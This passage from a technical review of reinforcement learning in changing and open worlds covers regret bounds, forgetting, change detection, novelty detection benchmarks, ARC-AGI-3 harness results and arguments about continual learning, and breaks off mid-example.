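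Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change by a *variation budget* $B$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k \right| \leq B$$

A single jump of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as 500 steps of 0.001. For a fixed number of arms, they proved that the best regret any policy can guarantee is of the order

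$$T^{2/3} B^{1/3}$$

The exponents come from a particularly unhelpful world.

1. Divide the $T$ steps into batches of $n$ steps. In each batch one arm, picked afresh at random, has mean $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and all the others have mean $1/2$.
2. Telling such arms apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. If $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the batch is over before the agent can reliably find the good arm. It loses about $\varepsilon n = \sqrt{n}$ per batch, or $T/\sqrt{n}$ in total.
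3. Each new batch uses about $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so $B \approx \varepsilon T/n = T/n^{3/2}$. Solving for $n$ gives $(T/B)^{2/3}$, and the total loss becomes $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$.

Leaving out constant factors, a budget of $B = 1$ gives a regret of 10,000 over a million steps, or 0.01 per step. Over a billion steps, the regret per step falls to 0.001. So if the budget stays fixed, the agent's average performance approaches the oracle's.

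If the budget grows in proportion to time, with $B = T/1{,}000$, the regret is 100,000 over a million steps and 100 million over a billion, which is 0.1 per step in both cases. The batches in the argument are now always 100 steps long, so the agent has 100 steps to find each good arm however long it runs, and what it learned about earlier ones is useless. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for gradual change that never dies down.

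A permanent loss of 0.1 per step may be acceptable, and the bound describes only the worst world within the budget. The garden's seasons, for example, use up budget in proportion to time, but a robot that knows the date loses nothing to them.

### From bandits to MDPs

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) extends dynamic regret to MDPs by treating each policy as an arm and each episode as one pull. In the budget it uses for one standard algorithm, a change in transition probabilities counts $H$ times as much as a change of the same size in reward, where $H$ is the length of the episode, because a bad transition can reduce the reward at every later step.

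Wei and Luo credit Mao and colleagues (2021) with the rate $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ for small episodic MDPs when the designer knows $B$ in advance, which is seldom the case. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, was supposed to reach the same rate without knowing $B$, and to do better if changes are few and sudden. They claim a regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$ when the rules change $L - 1$ times, which gives $L$ stretches of fixed rules.

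Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) dispute that proof in *DARLING*. They argue that a central lemma conditions on an event that changes a probability distribution but still uses the original distribution in its calculations. They say this error invalidates the regret bound and that they know of no way to fix it. Because they also propose a rival method, an independent check would be useful. The bandit result does not depend on this proof.

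For sudden changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that in small MDPs, the regret over $T$ episodes with $N$ changes is at least of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If the environment keeps changing every 1,000 episodes, $N$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does this lower bound.

### Forgetting old data

An agent can forget by starting afresh at fixed intervals, using only the latest observations (a *sliding window*), or discounting old ones as the constant step size does. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that versions of all three reach the best possible order of regret in bandits with a variation budget. The interval, window or discount is hard to choose because the right setting depends on how fast the world changes.

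Deep reinforcement learning algorithms such as DQN and SAC train repeatedly on stored past experience, called the *replay buffer*. After the environment changes, much of this data no longer matches it. The network's weights also retain old value estimates for states the agent has stopped visiting.

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, deal with the old values directly. During training their method picks states at random from the whole state space, whether or not the agent has been there lately, and pulls their values towards a baseline $b$:

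$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,Q(s, a) + \eta\, b$$

If $\eta = 0.01$, a hundred such pulls leave 37% of the original distance from the baseline. States the agent still visits also receive ordinary updates, which counteract the pull. Whether forgetting helps depends on how wrong the old value might be by now. If the old value was off by 1 at the last visit, the true value moves by at most 0.01 per step, and the baseline is off by 5, then by the paper's error bound the agent should keep the old value for the first 400 steps and drop it after that. In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the method forgets gradually.

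Störck and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks that change during training, with ten runs each. In one task, a car has to rock its way out of a valley while its engine loses power. Adding the method to DQN or SAC improved the average return on all six tasks. It also had the best average rank of all the methods, but its lead over PPO was small and not statistically significant. PPO learns only from fresh experience, so it has no buffer of outdated experience. It had the highest return on three tasks, failed to learn a fourth, and got worse late in training on a fifth.

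The forgetting method also outperformed DQN and SAC when the tasks stayed constant, so some of the benefit probably has little to do with change. It also needs to generate realistic states at random, which is easy for a car with a position and a speed but much harder for camera images. This deliberate forgetting differs from the damage that continued training can do to a network, which loses useful skills as well.

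### Detecting the change

Forgetting at a constant rate discards useful data even when the environment isn't changing. An algorithm with a *change detector* keeps all its data until there is evidence of a change, then discards the old data and starts again. A typical detector takes the recorded values of one quantity, tries every point at which they could be split, and signals a change if the averages before and after any split differ by more than chance would explain.

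MASTER also contains tests for change, but Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated in 2024 that these could not raise an alarm in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps. The kitchen robot, at ten steps a second, would need almost four years to take that many. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion steps.

They then ran MASTER and several conventional detectors on five-armed bandits, with 4,000 runs of 100,000 steps per setting. In the moderate version, each change moved the means of some arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the subtle version, each change made the worst arm the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. The table shows how many changes GLR-klUCB, an established method, declared on average when the actual changes were evenly spaced.

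| Changes that took place | Declared, moderate version | Declared, subtle version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 136.9 | 83.8 |
| 3,163 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

MASTER declared no changes in any setting, and its regret was much like that of an algorithm that restarts at random. The conventional detectors had the lowest regret overall, although they too missed most changes when these came a hundred steps apart or less. Missing a change can add little regret. If the new best arm is better by only 0.01, an agent that misses the change loses 0.01 per step.

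A detector can't detect a change in an arm that the agent doesn't pull, so GLR-klUCB makes the agent try every arm from time to time. In these experiments, similar methods without forced trials had even lower regret, presumably because the extra pulls added more regret than the extra detections prevented.

Detection is harder in an MDP because there is more to monitor. DARLING adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm. At regular intervals, it inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and it uses the data from these episodes only to detect change. It keeps a reward record for every combination of state, action and step in the episode, and a transition record for every pairing of such a combination with a possible next state. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, there are 20,000 reward records and 2 million transition records. If the detector signals a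 change in any of them, the learner discards what it has learned and restarts.

Gerogiannis and colleagues report that DARLING outperformed competing methods in their tests. Its guarantees hold only if changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the places where they happen. People would not want a kitchen robot that occasionally acts at random to check for changes, because it could break glasses. If the robot restarted all its learning because of a new dishwasher latch, it would also lose what it knows about wiping counters.

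Updating only the affected part of an agent's knowledge can be slow. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) shows that after the rules for a single state and action change, correcting the value function can take computing time almost proportional to the number of states. This is a worst-case result and assumes a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. One change can affect the values of many states, as when a locked door changes the best route from every room in a building. Adding a new state–action pair is considerably easier.

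### Inferring the hidden context

If old conditions come back, an agent can keep what it learned about each and work out which one it is in now. In the *hidden-mode MDP*, which Khetarpal and colleagues trace to work by Choi and colleagues in 2000, the world switches between a few modes that the agent cannot observe.

In the garden, this can require very little evidence. Suppose the robot knows both seasons' success rates and is 95% sure that it is summer when it fails on the short path. A failure there is ten times as likely in winter (50%) as in summer (5%), so by Bayes' rule the probability of winter rises from 5% to 34%. The short path is the better choice only while that probability is below one third, so the robot switches to the long path after a single failure. A robot that only tracked the short path's success rate with a step size of 0.01 would need about 40 winter trips before its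 estimate fell below 80%.

A robot that infers the season quickly will sometimes switch to the long path for no good reason, because one trip in twenty fails even in summer. The long path works equally well all year, so a robot taking it learns nothing more about the season. The robot therefore has to try the short path occasionally or know that winters end.

All this assumes that the robot has a complete list of modes. A robot with only summer and winter modes will treat a flooded lawn as an icy one. According to Störck and colleagues, few methods address a single environment that may change at every step. They cite two, by Xie and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2025), that learn the hidden variables from experience instead of starting from a list of modes.

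### Adapting without changing the weights

A large sequence model can do something similar without an explicit list of modes or an explicit use of Bayes' rule. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the model receives a record of recent observations, actions and rewards along with the current observation, and chooses its next action from all of it:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$$

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour through a record, or context, $C_t$, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. One way to train such a model is *algorithm distillation*. Researchers save the complete learning histories of ordinary agents, from clumsy beginnings to competent play, and train the model to imitate them. Given a new task's history as context, the model can then continue improving by itself.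 This is attractive for deployment because behaviour adapts within a few steps and nobody has to run a training algorithm on the robot.

A change in the environment makes the model's context unreliable. If the model treats all of it as evidence about one fixed task, a thousand steps from before the change will outweigh the hundred steps since, just as in the running average. Which parts are out of date depends on what changed. The record of how objects move is still accurate after a change in reward, but old outcomes are misleading after a change in dynamics. Deleting old context is risky because it becomes useful again if the old conditions return.

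The length of the context also limits which changes the system can detect. If the robot acts ten times a second, a context of 10,000 steps covers less than 17 minutes. That might be enough to notice a wet floor, but the system could detect wear that builds up over months only if it also stored summaries or retrieved older records.

Run and Ding point out that many evaluations measure how well a model handles new tasks, or whether a longer context raises its average score. A model can do well on both without having to recover from a change, so these results are weak evidence that it can. A more direct test would change the rules partway through the context, measure how long the model takes to recover, and then change them back.

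## Open worlds: situations the designer did not foresee

The garden robot started with two known seasons and only had to identify the current one. In a kitchen, events can also happen that nobody listed in advance.

An *open world* is an environment in which objects, events or tasks can appear that were absent from both the agent's training and the designer's specification. It is easy to confuse with other difficulties:

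- The lamp over the sink grows dimmer. This is a changing world. Brightness was always one of the robot's inputs, and only its value drifts.
- The family inherits a thousand plates. This is a large world. The robot has never seen these plates, but it knows what a plate is and how to grip one.
- The cupboard is closed. This is a partly observed world. The robot knows what sort of things might be inside, and it can open the door to find out.

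Then the family gets a dog that steals food. The robot puts a roast chicken on the counter, turns to the sink, and turns back to find the dish empty. Its designer assumed that food stays where the robot leaves it, so the robot's model of the kitchen doesn't include anything that takes food.

Openness therefore depends on the specification as well as the world. If the designer had included animals that take food in the specification, the dog's location would be another hidden variable, like the contents of the cupboard.

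### Novel to whom, and for what task?

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded much of the work on this problem, including a programme called SAIL-ON. With DARPA's support, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, defined novelty by comparison with what an agent has already encountered. A state of the world $\check{w}$ is novel at time $t$ if

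$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_{\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

$E_t$ is the record of all the world states the agent has experienced, $D_{\mathcal{T}}$ measures how much two states differ for the purposes of task $\mathcal{T}$, and $\delta$ is a threshold. Suppose the task is stacking plates, the measure is the difference in diameter, and the threshold is 3 centimetres. For a robot that has handled plates of 20 and 27 centimetres, a 25-centimetre plate is not novel, because it is within 2 centimetres of a familiar one, but a 40-centimetre platter is. If the task were sorting plates by colour, the 25-centimetre plate could be novel and the platter familiar.

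The record $E_t$ contains complete states of the world, which the robot never sees. Boult and colleagues therefore distinguish *world novelty*, defined as above, from *observation novelty*, which makes the same comparison using only what reaches the sensors. *Agent novelty* means that the agent itself fails to match an observation to anything it knows. The three can disagree:

| Type | What happens | Kitchen example |
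|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | The world is novel, but the observations are not | A gas leak, for a robot that cannot smell |
| Faux | The world is familiar, but it looks novel | A smear on the camera |
| Ignored | Something is novel, but the agent doesn't register it | The robot takes the dog for a cushion |
| Managed | The world is novel, but performance hardly suffers | Square plates that stack like round ones |

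Boult and colleagues measure performance by regret, which they define as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their agent chose each push by simulating its effect, and they left its simulation unchanged while they altered the world. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length made its predictions wrong but didn't hurt its performance. A constant sideways force did hurt performance, because it changes which push is correct. A large change in the world can therefore be harmless, and prediction error alone is a poor guide to how much a novelty matters. Regret can also miss a harmful novelty. If the sideways force is stronger than the cart's own push, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so the agent has no regret.

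The definition does not separate an open world from a changing one, because a shift in how often familiar things occur, or a lamp that has become dim enough, can also count as novelty. The measure is also hard to choose, because nobody knows in advance which features of an unforeseen event will matter. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) combines the separate spaces for world, observation and agent into one, but its definition still works only if that space and its measure capture the novelty in question.

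### Detection and false alarms

Researchers usually divide the agent's job into detecting a novelty, characterising it and accommodating it. In the kitchen, the robot has to notice that the chicken has gone, work out that a dog took it, and start putting food in the fridge. A mistake in characterising the novelty leads to the wrong response. If the robot concludes that its camera is faulty, it will recalibrate the camera and keep leaving food where the dog can reach it.

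The SAIL-ON working group on novelty sorted novelties into a hierarchy, part of which appears in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). One level covers new classes and attributes of things that have no will of their own, which would include the plates but not the dog.

Detecting novelty is harder than spotting unusual events. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a novelty, which is a sign that the agent's model needs revision, from an *outlier*, a rare event that the model already allows for. For example, a glass that slips from the gripper once in twenty attempts is an outlier.

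One way to tell a novelty from an ordinary failure is to wait for a second surprise. WorldCloner, an agent described in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), learns rules about what each action does. It starts relearning when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions repeatedly fail in the same state. Suppose the kitchen robot makes 100 grips a day and 5% of them slip. If it treated every slip as a novelty, it would raise five false alarms a day. If it waited for two slips in a row, it would raise about one every four days. But the robot would be slow to notice a dog that steals one meal in twenty, because the thefts would cause failures at the same rate as ordinary slips.

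Feeney and colleagues measured the trade-off with images from a modified version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and builds a pogo stick. They inserted unfamiliar objects, such as jukeboxes and explosives, and tested five visual detectors. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the frames with a novel object, the best detector also flagged 78% of the ordinary frames. When they required 80% of flagged frames to be novel, every detector caught less than 3% of the novel frames.

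The results were better for whole episodes and for changes that affected the game itself, such as the addition of a thief, a computer-controlled character that hinders the player. A detector that combined images with the game's internal data caught 75% of the altered episodes, with an average delay of about 13 frames, and 95% of its alarms were correct. However, it raised a false alarm in 22% of ordinary episodes. The published rates imply that about 85% of the test episodes were altered, which is why most of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of episodes were altered, the same detector would produce about 30 false alarms for every correct one.

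The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A robot that asks its owner a question wastes a minute, but one that restarts its learning, as DARLING does, discards knowledge that is still useful.

### Changing a familiar task without warning

To measure how agents respond to unforeseen changes, researchers let an agent master a task and then change the task. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides software for doing this in small grid worlds. It distinguishes three kinds of change by their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes the best solution longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* leaves it equally long but different.

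The demonstration used a delta on a 6-by-6 grid with a locked door and two keys. A PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps while one key opened the door, and then the environment changed so that only the other key did. The agent's performance fell to 0.05, where a random agent scores zero, and rose to 0.22 after one more episode. Learning to pick up the other key took about 300,000 steps, more than half the original training time, and the reward leveled off at 0.8, which was lower than before the change.

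The WorldCloner experiments compared three agents on 8-by-8 grids. PPO learned only from real steps. DreamerV2 learned a neural model of the world and trained its policy entirely on experience simulated by that model. WorldCloner mixed 60% real experience with 40% simulated from its rules. The table shows how many real steps each needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
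|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless (shortcut) | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |

When the old key fails, WorldCloner deletes the rule that this key opens the door. It then practises in a simulation where the door stays shut, so its policy no longer assigns a high value to the spot in front of the door and the agent explores elsewhere. After the other key opens the door, the agent adds a new rule and practises with it. DreamerV2 recovered from the key change in fewer real steps, but it needed 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

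DreamerV2 failed on the shortcut because it had learned that lava kills. Its longer route still worked, so it never touched the lava or got the evidence that would have corrected its model. More simulated practice only repeated the old prediction. The same problem occurs when a bandit arm changes but the agent never pulls it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared a range of exploration methods on a similar lava shortcut, and some of them never found it either.

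A new barrier is easier to notice than a new shortcut because a barrier stops the old behaviour from working. The kitchen robot will find out about the dog, but it could keep opening the dishwasher by hand for a year after the family buys one that opens by itself.

These novelties are mild, because Balloch and colleagues keep the goal, the possible actions and the observation format fixed, and WorldCloner reads each object's type, colour and position directly from the game. A robot with a camera would first have to form the concept of the dog. Boult and colleagues also argue that any procedure for generating novelties from a fixed set of worlds and transformations describes a closed world. By that argument, coping with everything NovGrid can generate does not show that an agent can cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

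### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents on unfamiliar games without giving them the rules or the goal. *Schema* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 squares, with later levels that combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

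The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice the human number gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more.

People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI systems scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same page also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game.

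With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games at four settings of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
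| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model, so most of the points it lost on the Standard harness were probably due to poor record-keeping rather than an inability to work out the rules. An agent that loses its earlier conclusions about a game's hidden rules has to take extra actions to rediscover them.

The 99.9% figure spread widely alongside 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had itself printed, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness can matter, as Sol's scores tripled with retained reasoning and compression turned on. The Standard figure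 is the right one for comparing models, but the higher figure is more relevant to what a deployed system could do, since its makers are unlikely to switch off its memory.

No newer official score for Astra had appeared by late October, when EconoTimes (2026) still reported the September results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other systems, including one from May 2026 that keeps learning from game to game and scored 63.1% on the public games, which developers can study beforehand.

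With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and planned with them, a very different kind of adaptation from PPO's 300,000 steps with two keys. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

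ARC Prize itself notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have a narrow format, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. Determinism makes learning much easier, because a single failed prediction proves that a rule is wrong, whereas for a kitchen robot it may only mean that its grip slipped. Nothing in the games changes until the player moves. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 also hardly needs to detect novelty, since everything is unfamiliar from the first move. A kitchen robot has to notice the rare new thing in a familiar kitchen without raising false alarms on ordinary days.

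### Would enough data make everything familiar?

One objection is that novelty is a problem only for agents with narrow training. If a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data includes many accounts of dogs stealing food. For such a model, the kitchen might be a large world rather than an open one.

The formula for novelty gives this objection some support. If the measure stays fixed, each addition to $E_t$ can reduce the distance to the nearest familiar state but never increase it, so fewer things count as novel. Astra's results also support the objection, because Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly even though their designers had kept language and outside knowledge out of them. Broad training may therefore help even with things absent from the training data.

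Behdin and colleagues take the opposite view, that no amount of training data can prepare an agent for everything it will observe after deployment. They base this on the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is too complex for any agent within it to represent fully. This argument is from principle and doesn't include an estimate of how often a particular robot would meet something new.

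That depends on how many rare kinds of event there are. Suppose there are 20,000 kinds of odd kitchen event, and each happens on average once in 10,000 years of operating one kitchen. A robot would meet about two such events a year. Training data that covered 1,000 kitchen-years would miss about 90% of the kinds, so most of these events would be new to the robot. Data that covered 100,000 kitchen-years would miss almost none. But if there are also far larger numbers of even rarer kinds, the robot will keep meeting new ones, and each further reduction in how often this happens will take much more data than the last.

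An agent can also know about an event without being able to deal with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2025), a review of applications on physical robots, found that training in simulation works best for walking and navigation, whose dynamics are relatively stable and easy to simulate. It has been less successful for more varied tasks such as picking up and placing objects, which make up much of the work in a kitchen. The review predates the latest models, so it is weak evidence about what they can do.

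Some facts are also missing from any training set because they concern one household. A model may have learned from its training data that dogs steal chicken, but it has to learn in the kitchen that that household's dog waits until the tap is running.

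## Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

A robot can pick up on a habit like the dog's only if it keeps learning after delivery, and most deployed agents don't. Their makers train a policy, freeze it, and use it until its performance drops so far that someone retrains it. AlphaGo and the Gran Turismo agent both worked this way. Behdin and colleagues call this approach *train-then-fix* and think it is wrong for any agent that still receives a reward signal in use and cannot master its whole environment. Judging whether they are right requires defining what counts as stopping, which is hard.

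### A world that never repeats

In a standard MDP with finitely many states, some fixed policy is optimal, so an agent that finds it has nothing more to learn. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, replace the MDP with a model that assumes much less, the *history process*. A history is the complete sequence of actions and observations so far. The environment is a function of that history and the agent's next action:

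$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all finite histories, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ the set of probability distributions over observations. Given any history and action, $e$ gives the probability of each possible next observation. A fully observed MDP is the special case in which the latest observation is the only part of the history that matters.

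A history never repeats, because each one is longer than the last. With only two actions and two observations, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories of ten steps. On Tuesday the kitchen may look exactly as it did on Monday, but the history now includes Monday and whatever the dog learned from it. In this model a true reset is impossible, because putting everything back in its place adds another event to the history.

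An agent can't store all of this, so it compresses the history $h_t$ into a summary $S(h_t)$, and its policy chooses an action from the summary. A separate function, the *learning rule* $\sigma$, uses the history to select the policy:

$$\pi_t = \sigma(h_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid S(h_t))$$

The agent has stopped learning once $\sigma$ returns the same policy whatever happens next.

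In this model, anything may depend on anything, so no one can guarantee in advance that an agent will do well. Bowling and Elelimy instead judge the agent afterwards, by whether some systematic change to its policies would have earned more reward in the situations it encountered.

### What counts as stopping

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define *continual reinforcement learning* as the class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. They make this precise with a *basis* $\Lambda_B$, a set of simple agents that a learning agent switches between as its experience grows. In a typical case, each member of the basis is one setting of a neural network's weights. An agent $\lambda$ stops learning if there is some possible history $h$ after which it acts like a single member $\lambda_B$ forever:

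$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every continuation } h' \text{ that can follow } h$$

A problem is continual, relative to that basis, if none of the best agents ever settles in this way. The best agents are those that perform best, by the designer's chosen measure, among all the agents the designer could build. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) adopts this definition and likewise describes stopping as permanently adopting one fixed base behaviour.

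The choice of basis can change whether a problem is continual. Suppose the garden robot can see the season and does best by taking the short path in summer and the long path in winter. If the basis contains only "always short" and "always long", the best agent switches between them twice a year forever, and the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "short in summer, long in winter", the best agent adopts that rule on the first day and never learns again, even though the robot makes the same trips as before.

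Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem has some other basis under which it is no longer continual. They think the definition is still meaningful because, in practice, the hardware and the network architecture limit which bases a designer can use. This is a reasonable defense for any particular robot, but it means that the need for continual learning depends on both the environment and the machine, and a bigger machine could remove it.

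The definition also doesn't require the switching to improve the agent's performance. An agent that picks new random weights every minute never settles, so it counts as a continual learner, though not one of the best. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever settle.

Behdin and colleagues use checkers as their example of a problem where learning can stop. Researchers solved the game in 2007, and their program plays it perfectly with a fixed policy. Even here, whether to stop learning depends on how performance is measured. Perfect play on both sides leads to a draw, so the program can't lose, but a program that studied a particular opponent's bad habits might win more often. The kitchen robot has no policy that has been proven perfect, and nobody can list the situations it will face.

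### From a big world to endless learning

Behdin and colleagues' argument has this form:

1. The world is more complex than the agent can represent, or than it can learn with the time and computing power available.
2. So no fixed policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation to come.
3. The agent goes on receiving feedback about how well it is doing.
4. So the best agent goes on learning.

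They call a deployment that satisfies these conditions *measurable*.

Premise 1 is close to the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. Limited capacity can make continued learning worthwhile even if the world's rules never change. Suppose the robot can store a single number, the force of its grip, and its sensors show after each grip what the right force would have been. Glasses need 2 newtons and pans need 10. The robot handles 100 glasses, then 100 pans, then 100 glasses again, and so on. The best fixed force is 6 newtons, which is always wrong by 4, for an average squared error of 16. A robot that moves its number a tenth of the way towards the right force after each grip starts every batch with an error of 8, but that error shrinks by a tenth with each item. Its average squared error is

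$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=0}^{99} \left(8 \times 0.9^k\right)^2 \approx \frac{64}{100 \times 0.19} \approx 3.4$$

The robot does better because neighbouring items are alike, so it can adjust its one number to suit the current kind of item. If glasses and pans arrived in random order, the same learning rule would give an error of about 16.8, slightly worse than the fixed force. Behdin and colleagues cite a similar 2007 result by Sutton, Koop and Silver, who found that tracking can beat convergence in a stationary environment if the agent's observations are incomplete.

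A robot that recognises glasses and pans and stores a number for each makes no errors, so it can stop learning. This is the argument for larger models, since with enough capacity a big world becomes a small one. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical study of decision-makers with limited memory, finds that this depends on whether memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem. If it does, losses shrink towards zero. If it doesn't, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all possible states of the world, even though it has more memory than before. Models probably grow faster than the complexity of one kitchen, but a market full of other learning programs might grow more complex as fast as models grow larger.

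In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of capacity is enough. They treat the agent as a finite machine running inside its environment. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which suitable patterns can carry out any computation while the rest of the grid keeps changing. Because the agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded world, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a related reason. A complete model of the world would include the agent, so the agent would need a model of itself as big as itself, leaving no room for anything else.

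These are sound reasons to think that an agent can't do everything, but premise 2, which is about whether it can do its own job, doesn't follow from them. A thermostat is also tiny compared with the world, yet a fixed rule works well for years because almost nothing in the world affects when the heating should come on.

Lewandowski and colleagues do prove that an agent which stops learning is suboptimal, but only for agents that pursue a special goal called *interactivity*. In its ideal form, this is

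$$\mathbb{K}(\text{future}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's stream of inputs and outputs. Doing the same thing forever scores low because the future is simple. Acting at random scores low too, because the past doesn't help to predict the future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but learnable from experience. The version in the proof measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent whose predictions never change scores zero by construction. A robot whose goal is clean counters is a different case, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

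### Alternatives to constant updates

Even if premise 2 is true, a frozen policy might be so close to the best that the difference isn't worth the trouble. Behdin and colleagues answer that broad training gives the agent a good start, but that the conditions seen in training limit its benefits. They don't estimate the remaining loss, which may be negligible for the plates and the dishwasher latch but considerable for the family's own habits.

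Adaptation in context is a harder case for Behdin and colleagues, because behaviour changes while the weights stay frozen, as when GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. They accept that this can count as a continual learning rule, but call it an open question whether a finite context leaves enough room to explore and to trace a delayed reward back to the action that produced it. Accepting this means their thesis no longer rules out frozen weights, and a robot with a fixed network and a well-kept record of its experience might satisfy it.

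The same goes for scheduled retraining, which Behdin and colleagues also accept as a legitimate learning rule. They object to people triggering it from outside, because the agent then adapts only as fast as its engineers notice a problem and know how to fix it. They think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring another planet. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, though, it makes no difference who triggers the update. If the engineers count as part of the learning system, a policy they retrain every ten days forever never settles.

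What remains is a disagreement about how often to update, and that depends on costs. Suppose the robot's success rate falls by $d$ percentage points a day after each update, and an update costs as much as losing $c$ points for one day, counting computation, testing and the risk of making things worse. With $T$ days between updates, the average daily loss is

$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/d}$. If $d = 0.1$ and $c = 5$, the robot should get an update every ten days. If the cost of an update fell to a hundredth of that, the best interval would be one day. Constant learning is the limit in which updates cost nothing. The sum also assumes steady decline, so it says little about a sudden change, where waiting even a few days for the next update may be too long.

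### Toy problems with a fair comparison

Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning $Q(s,a)$, in a grid world that switches at random among ten sets of rules, on average once every 1,000 steps. The agent can't see which rules are in force. One version kept a constant step size of 0.1, and the other gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that never stopped learning earned more reward on average. The researchers call this conclusion unsurprising because they built the environment so that no fixed policy could be optimal.

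Behdin and colleagues' *Rusting Pendulum* is closer to wear on a robot. The agent has to swing a rod up from hanging and balance it by applying a torque at the hinge. Its reward is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,A^2)$$
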